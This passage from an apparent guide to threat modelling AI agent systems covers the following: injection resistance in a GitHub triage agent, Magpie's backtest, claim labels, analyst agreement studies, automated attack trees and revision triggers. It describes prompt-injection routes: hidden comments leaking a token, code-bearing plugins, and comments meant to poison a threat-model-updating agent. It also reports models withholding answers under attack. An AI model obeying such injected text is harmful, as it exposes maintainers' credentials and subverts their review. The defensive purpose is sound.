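Resistance can also reduce usefulness. In the replay of the GitHub attacks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave no answer for 16 of the 43 items, and Opus 5.5 also often gave none. An outsider could exploit this to keep a bug report from being processed. In 24 runs, Sonnet completed the legitimate task and pointed out the injection, which is much more useful to a maintainer than no answer.

For the triage agent in the running example, the team should remove the token and restrict the network before comparing models, because those measures protect the token whichever model the agent uses. The choice of model then mainly affects the labels. A small model such as GPT-5.6 Luna may be adequate if a wrong label only delays a bug report, but if the label decides whether anyone looks at a security report, the team needs a more resistant model and a person to check the result.

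## How can a team check its threat model and keep it current?

A threat model can omit an attack, rate one wrongly, or rely on a control that doesn't work, and each of these faults needs a different test. For example, a team with a complete attack tree and careful ratings can still lose the token because its network rule can be bypassed and nobody has tried to do so.

| Fault | How it could arise in the running example | Test |
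|---|---|---|
| Missing attack | The token is also in a file on disk, and the tree has no leaf for it | Check that every past attack and bug report has a leaf; ask a second team to draw its own tree |
| Wrong rating | The team rates L1 as unlikely because the model ignored one hidden comment | Have someone else grade the leaf independently, then measure it with a worthless token |
| Control that does not hold | The list of allowed hosts covers the shell but not the MCP tools | Attempt the step with the control on, and again with it off |

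A team can find some wrong ratings without any security knowledge. For example, looking up each pair of grades in a fixed risk table would have exposed the inconsistencies in OpenClaw's matrix. Checking other ratings requires data, and Van hamme and colleagues suggest calibrating expert judgement with red-team results or the system's own logs. A small test can show that a low rating is wrong but provides little evidence that it is right. One leaked token in ten attempts makes a success rate of 0.1% very implausible. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team needs about 300 independent attempts without a success.

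Repeating a test with the control switched off shows whether the test itself works. If a request to an unlisted host fails whether the control is on or off, the host may be down. The team should also try more than one way of carrying out the attack step. Some of Apache Magpie's deny rules turned out to have no effect, and its documentation warns that a rule against changing a file with the agent's editing tools doesn't stop a shell command from writing to it.

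Different kinds of test also find different faults. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, modelled the threats to AP2, Google's protocol for payments by AI agents, and built a scanner to look for them. One part of the scanner reads source code and settings, another compares the data formats that different components use, and the third attacks a running copy of the system. On the researchers' own test system, which had 18 planted faults, each part found at least one fault that the other two missed, and all three together missed four.

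### Magpie's backtest

A team can look for gaps in a threat model by applying it to problems the team already knows about. Magpie's maintainers did this with the procedure they use to sort vulnerability reports. They compare each report with a fixed sequence of outcomes, and the first match decides the result. The first seven outcomes close the report, for example because the component is unsupported, the attacker is out of scope, or the project has disclaimed the property. The maintainers check whether the report violates something Magpie promises only if none of these applies. A report that matches no outcome counts as a gap in the model. Because disclaimers are checked before promises, a careless disclaimer can close a report of a real vulnerability before anyone compares it with the promises.

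Before publishing the draft, Magpie's maintainers sorted about 40 past issues, pull requests and code-scanning alerts through it blind. They wanted to see whether the draft would have dismissed any problem that the project had in fact fixed. Three of its claims would have:

| Claim in the draft | Past problem it would have dismissed | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Development tools are unsupported | The program that runs skill tests followed links out of the sandbox | Development tools are in scope for Magpie's own contributors |
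| Deny rules are only advisory | Deny rules on writing files had no effect | Only deny rules for shell commands are advisory |
| Limits on which skill may call which approved operation are not a security boundary | The agent could edit the policy file for those operations | The disclaimer no longer covers the policy file |

The maintainers narrowed all three. They also wrote five new properties for past problems that the draft had not covered, raising the total from 31 to 36. In one, an outsider could crash a statistics dashboard by writing text that contained a crafted marker. In another, every project that adopted Magpie received a network allow-list containing the Apache Software Foundation's own hosts.

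A later review found two more overly broad claims that the backtest had missed. One could have led someone to dismiss a report that a malicious package had escaped Magpie's containment, on the grounds that the package was somebody else's software. After the November changes, the maintainers used the model to sort all the fixed problems again and dismissed none of them. This result is weaker evidence than the first, because they had already adjusted the model to fit those problems.

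The test also checks only whether the threat model wrongly rules out real problems. A threat model that never ruled out a report would pass, but using it would take up a lot of the team's time. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, notes that a single report may take hours or days to evaluate, even if the threat model shows that it isn't a vulnerability. Almost all of Magpie's test items were real problems, so a team should also include some reports that it was right to reject and check that the threat model still rules them out.

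A new project has no such history, but it can use attacks recorded elsewhere. The 43 attacks in the GitHub census would be a good start for the running example. The team would try to place each attack in one of its trees, and any attack that fits in none of them would reveal a gap.

Magpie's maintainers also repeat the backtest whenever someone proposes a change to the threat model. If the change would dismiss a past problem that the project fixed, they reject it until it is narrowed. This protects against attackers as well as mistakes. A reporter whose finding was rejected could comment that the team had agreed the behaviour was by design, hoping the agent that updates the threat model will copy this into the list of known non-findings. Each entry in that list must therefore cite a claim already in the threat model.

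### Labels and versions

Agents help to write Magpie's threat model, so a reader needs to know which claims a person has confirmed. Every claim has one of four labels:

| Label | Basis | Can it justify closing a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | A file written by the maintainers, cited by path and section | Yes |
| Maintainer, with a month | A member of the management committee confirmed it on the record | Yes |
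| Assumption, with a question number | A cautious default that nobody has confirmed | No, under Magpie's strict policy |
| Inferred, with a question number | The code, or the absence of a feature | Never |

The question number points to a list of open questions for the maintainers, so an unconfirmed claim stays visible until somebody answers. Apache Magpie also keeps 11 test cases for the skill that drafts the model, some of which cover the labels.

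A team may have to narrow a claim after answering a question about it. The maintainers want every tool to send credentials only over verified connections, but after checking the code, they limited the promise to eight named tools. A report about any other tool now counts as a gap and goes to a person.

No inferred or assumed claims remain in the current version. "Documented" means only that one of the project's files contains the claim. The file may be wrong or out of date, so a team that depends on a documented property still has to test it.

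The model also specifies the code it describes, one commit on the main branch, version 0.9.0.dev. The last release was 0.1.0, so someone who installed that release is running different code, and some of the properties may not hold for it. A later reader can also use the commit to list everything that has changed since the maintainers wrote the model.

The Apache Software Foundation advises anyone who deploys software to model their whole system, using the threat models of the individual products as input. A company that uses Magpie therefore can't rely on Magpie's threat model alone. For the running example, this means recording the versions of the AI model, the harness and each plugin, along with the permission settings and the release of any threat catalogue the team used.

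### How far analysts agree

A second opinion is useful only if analysts working separately find different threats, and the few available studies suggest they do. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) gave two teams of automotive experts the same system, a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle. After a day of training, the teams had two three-hour sessions.

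| | Team A | Team B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low-priority threats | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 6 |

Together, the teams found 19 distinct correct threats, and each team found about two thirds of them. Neither team reported an incorrect threat, so a reader of Team A's report would have had no sign that four high-priority threats were missing.

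The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many threats both teams missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of catching. If the teams worked independently and every threat was equally easy to find, the estimated total is

12 × 13 / 6 = 26,

which leaves seven threats that neither team found. Real threats differ in difficulty, and both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which makes this estimate too low. But the teams also used different methods, which may have reduced the overlap and made the estimate too high. Team A went through the diagram element by element, while Team B began with the most important assets. With only two teams, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people.

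Other studies provide little evidence about missed threats, because measuring them requires a complete list of the correct answers. In an experiment with two versions of STRIDE, participants drew different diagrams, and each needed its own list. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) used a single list and did not count missed threats. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) tested a guided tool with seven people, and four found every threat that the experts considered relevant. Guidance may well help, but the experts' list also has limits.

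Agreement can be much higher when people rate threats that someone has already written down. Aviv and colleagues asked eight raters from universities and industry to score 25 of their payment threats with AIVSS. The raters filled in 21 factors for each threat, and the researchers used these to calculate a severity grade, which matched the original one in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%). Agreement corrected for chance was 0.80, where 1 is perfect, but its 95% interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98.

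The raters in that study had a detailed scoring guide, two practice examples and a fixed description of the system. Without such detailed guidance, agreement can be poor even after training. In *An Empirical Study on Using Large Language Models* (2023), pairs of analysts, mostly students, labelled the impacts of past attacks and failures in software supply chains, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.34. Labelling impacts is a different task from grading severity, but the result suggests that a team should define each impact grade with examples before asking two people to use it.

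If a team has limited time, a second person is therefore probably more useful for drawing a new tree than for rating the existing one. That person shouldn't see the first tree beforehand.

### Attack trees from source code

If no second team is available, software can propose attacks. *ThreatForest*, a July 2026 paper from Amazon Web Services, describes a system of the same name that produces attack trees from a project's source code:

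1. An agent reads the repository and summarises the system, including its services, logins and data flows. A person confirms or corrects the summary.
2. Another agent interviews the person about anything the code doesn't show, such as whether the system is already in use.
3. A third agent writes a list of threats. The person removes false ones, changes priorities and adds missing ones.
4. For each threat, an agent draws a tree with AND and OR nodes.
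5. A small language model matches every step to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on conventional systems.
6. An agent writes a mitigation for each technique, and ordinary software estimates probabilities and compiles the report.

Ordinary software also checks most stages for missing fields and for references to components that don't exist, but it can't detect a well-formed tree that makes no sense. All three human checks happen before the trees are built, so nobody has reviewed the trees, techniques or mitigations when the report appears.

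The researchers ran the system on seven sample cloud applications and scored the results from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. They also asked one agent to produce everything in a single response:

| | ThreatForest | Single response |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matches to known techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |
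| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

Three language models graded each item, and a fourth could confirm or lower the grade but not raise it. Human experts could review the grades afterwards, but the published numbers don't depend on that review. A model from a different family gave grades within one level of the panel's in 97.6% of cases, but matched them exactly only about half the time. The researchers haven't yet measured whether human experts would agree with one another.

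The 0.29 is the share of technique matches that the panel considered defensible. The matching model turns each attack step and each technique description into a list of 768 numbers, **a** and **b**, and picks the technique with the highest cosine similarity,

(**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

Matching attack steps to techniques by text similarity finds similar wording, which isn't always the same action. One tree started from an insider who already had database access, and the system matched that condition to running code on a cloud service. A similarity cutoff meant to reject weak matches let through 1,584 of 1,585 steps. Asking a language model to name the technique directly worked more than twice as well. A team shouldn't rely on text similarity alone to look up controls.

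None of these scores measures how many attacks the system missed, because the researchers had no complete list to compare against. The system produced exactly 12 threats for every application, which suggests that the number came from its instructions rather than from the applications.

Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats by hand, then ran STRIDE-GPT, which generates threats with a language model, on five versions of the payment system. Its 124 suggestions covered 32 of the 48 threats at least partly, and two outside reviewers confirmed that the other 16 were genuine and distinct. Every suggestion matched something already in the catalogue. A team that gets no new threats from such a tool can't conclude that its own list is complete, since this tool missed a third of the threats that people had found.

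Automatically generated attack trees are still useful as a source of suggestions. With each run at under $8 and ten minutes, a team could generate new trees after every major change and compare them with its own. A person would then need to check whether any new attacks are possible in the actual system.

### When to revise the model

A threat model can become wrong even if nobody changes the code it describes. Aviv and colleagues found that the same payment protocol had different threats depending on how its parts were deployed. For example, one merchant could steal the payment credentials of another merchant's customer only if both merchants used the same credential service and the service failed to keep their records separate.

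A list of triggers is most useful if it names the part of the tree that each change affects. For the running example, it could look like this:

| Change | What to revisit |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | The success likelihood of L1 and L2, and the separate rating for overreach |
| New tool or MCP server | Objective 1 needs a new leaf if the tool returns outsiders' text, Objective 2 if it holds a copy of the token, and Objective 3 if it can send data |
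| New plugin source | The skill grade of L3. If anyone can publish there without review, the grade falls from High to Low and the likelihood of L3 rises from Moderate to High |
| Plugins that contain code | A new branch under the root, because such a plugin doesn't have to steer the model |
| Wider token permissions | The impact. If the token can change code again, impact returns from Moderate to High, which raises a risk of 6 to 9 while likelihood is High |
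| New host on the allow-list | L6, because that host may accept stolen data |
| The agent starts without a maintainer's approval | L1 and L2, which return from Moderate to High |
| Another agent starts reading the comments | L5, which can now create a new L1 |

Changing the approval mode affects more leaves in the attack tree for a developer's laptop. If the developer switches from manual approval to a reviewing model, the model becomes the control on every step that a person used to approve. The team should repeat the tests for those steps, because the evidence in the mapping table came from testing manual approval.

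Magpie's maintainers attach some triggers to code review, where people are less likely to forget them. Anyone who proposes a change to the permission settings must update the sections on trust boundaries and mitigations in the same pull request. A new skill that writes code can't pass review until the threat model has an entry for it. Each accepted risk in the May model has its own trigger. For instance, the maintainers accept having no limit on incoming email until someone reports that a flood has used up the agent's budget.

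Other changes never go through review. A vendor may update the harness or replace a model without changing its name, and the operator of an MCP server can rewrite its tool descriptions. Magpie's automated check compares proposed settings with an approved baseline, but it can't detect a setting that a maintainer edits on their own machine while debugging and forgets to restore. A team can catch some of these changes by having the workflow log its versions and settings at the start of each run and send an alert if they differ from those in the threat model.

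A regular review can catch changes that would not trigger a review on their own, but only if the team carries it out. Magpie's threat model includes a commitment to run a red-team exercise every quarter and lists each exercise as a reason to revise the model. However, the part written in May still lists the exercise as unscheduled.
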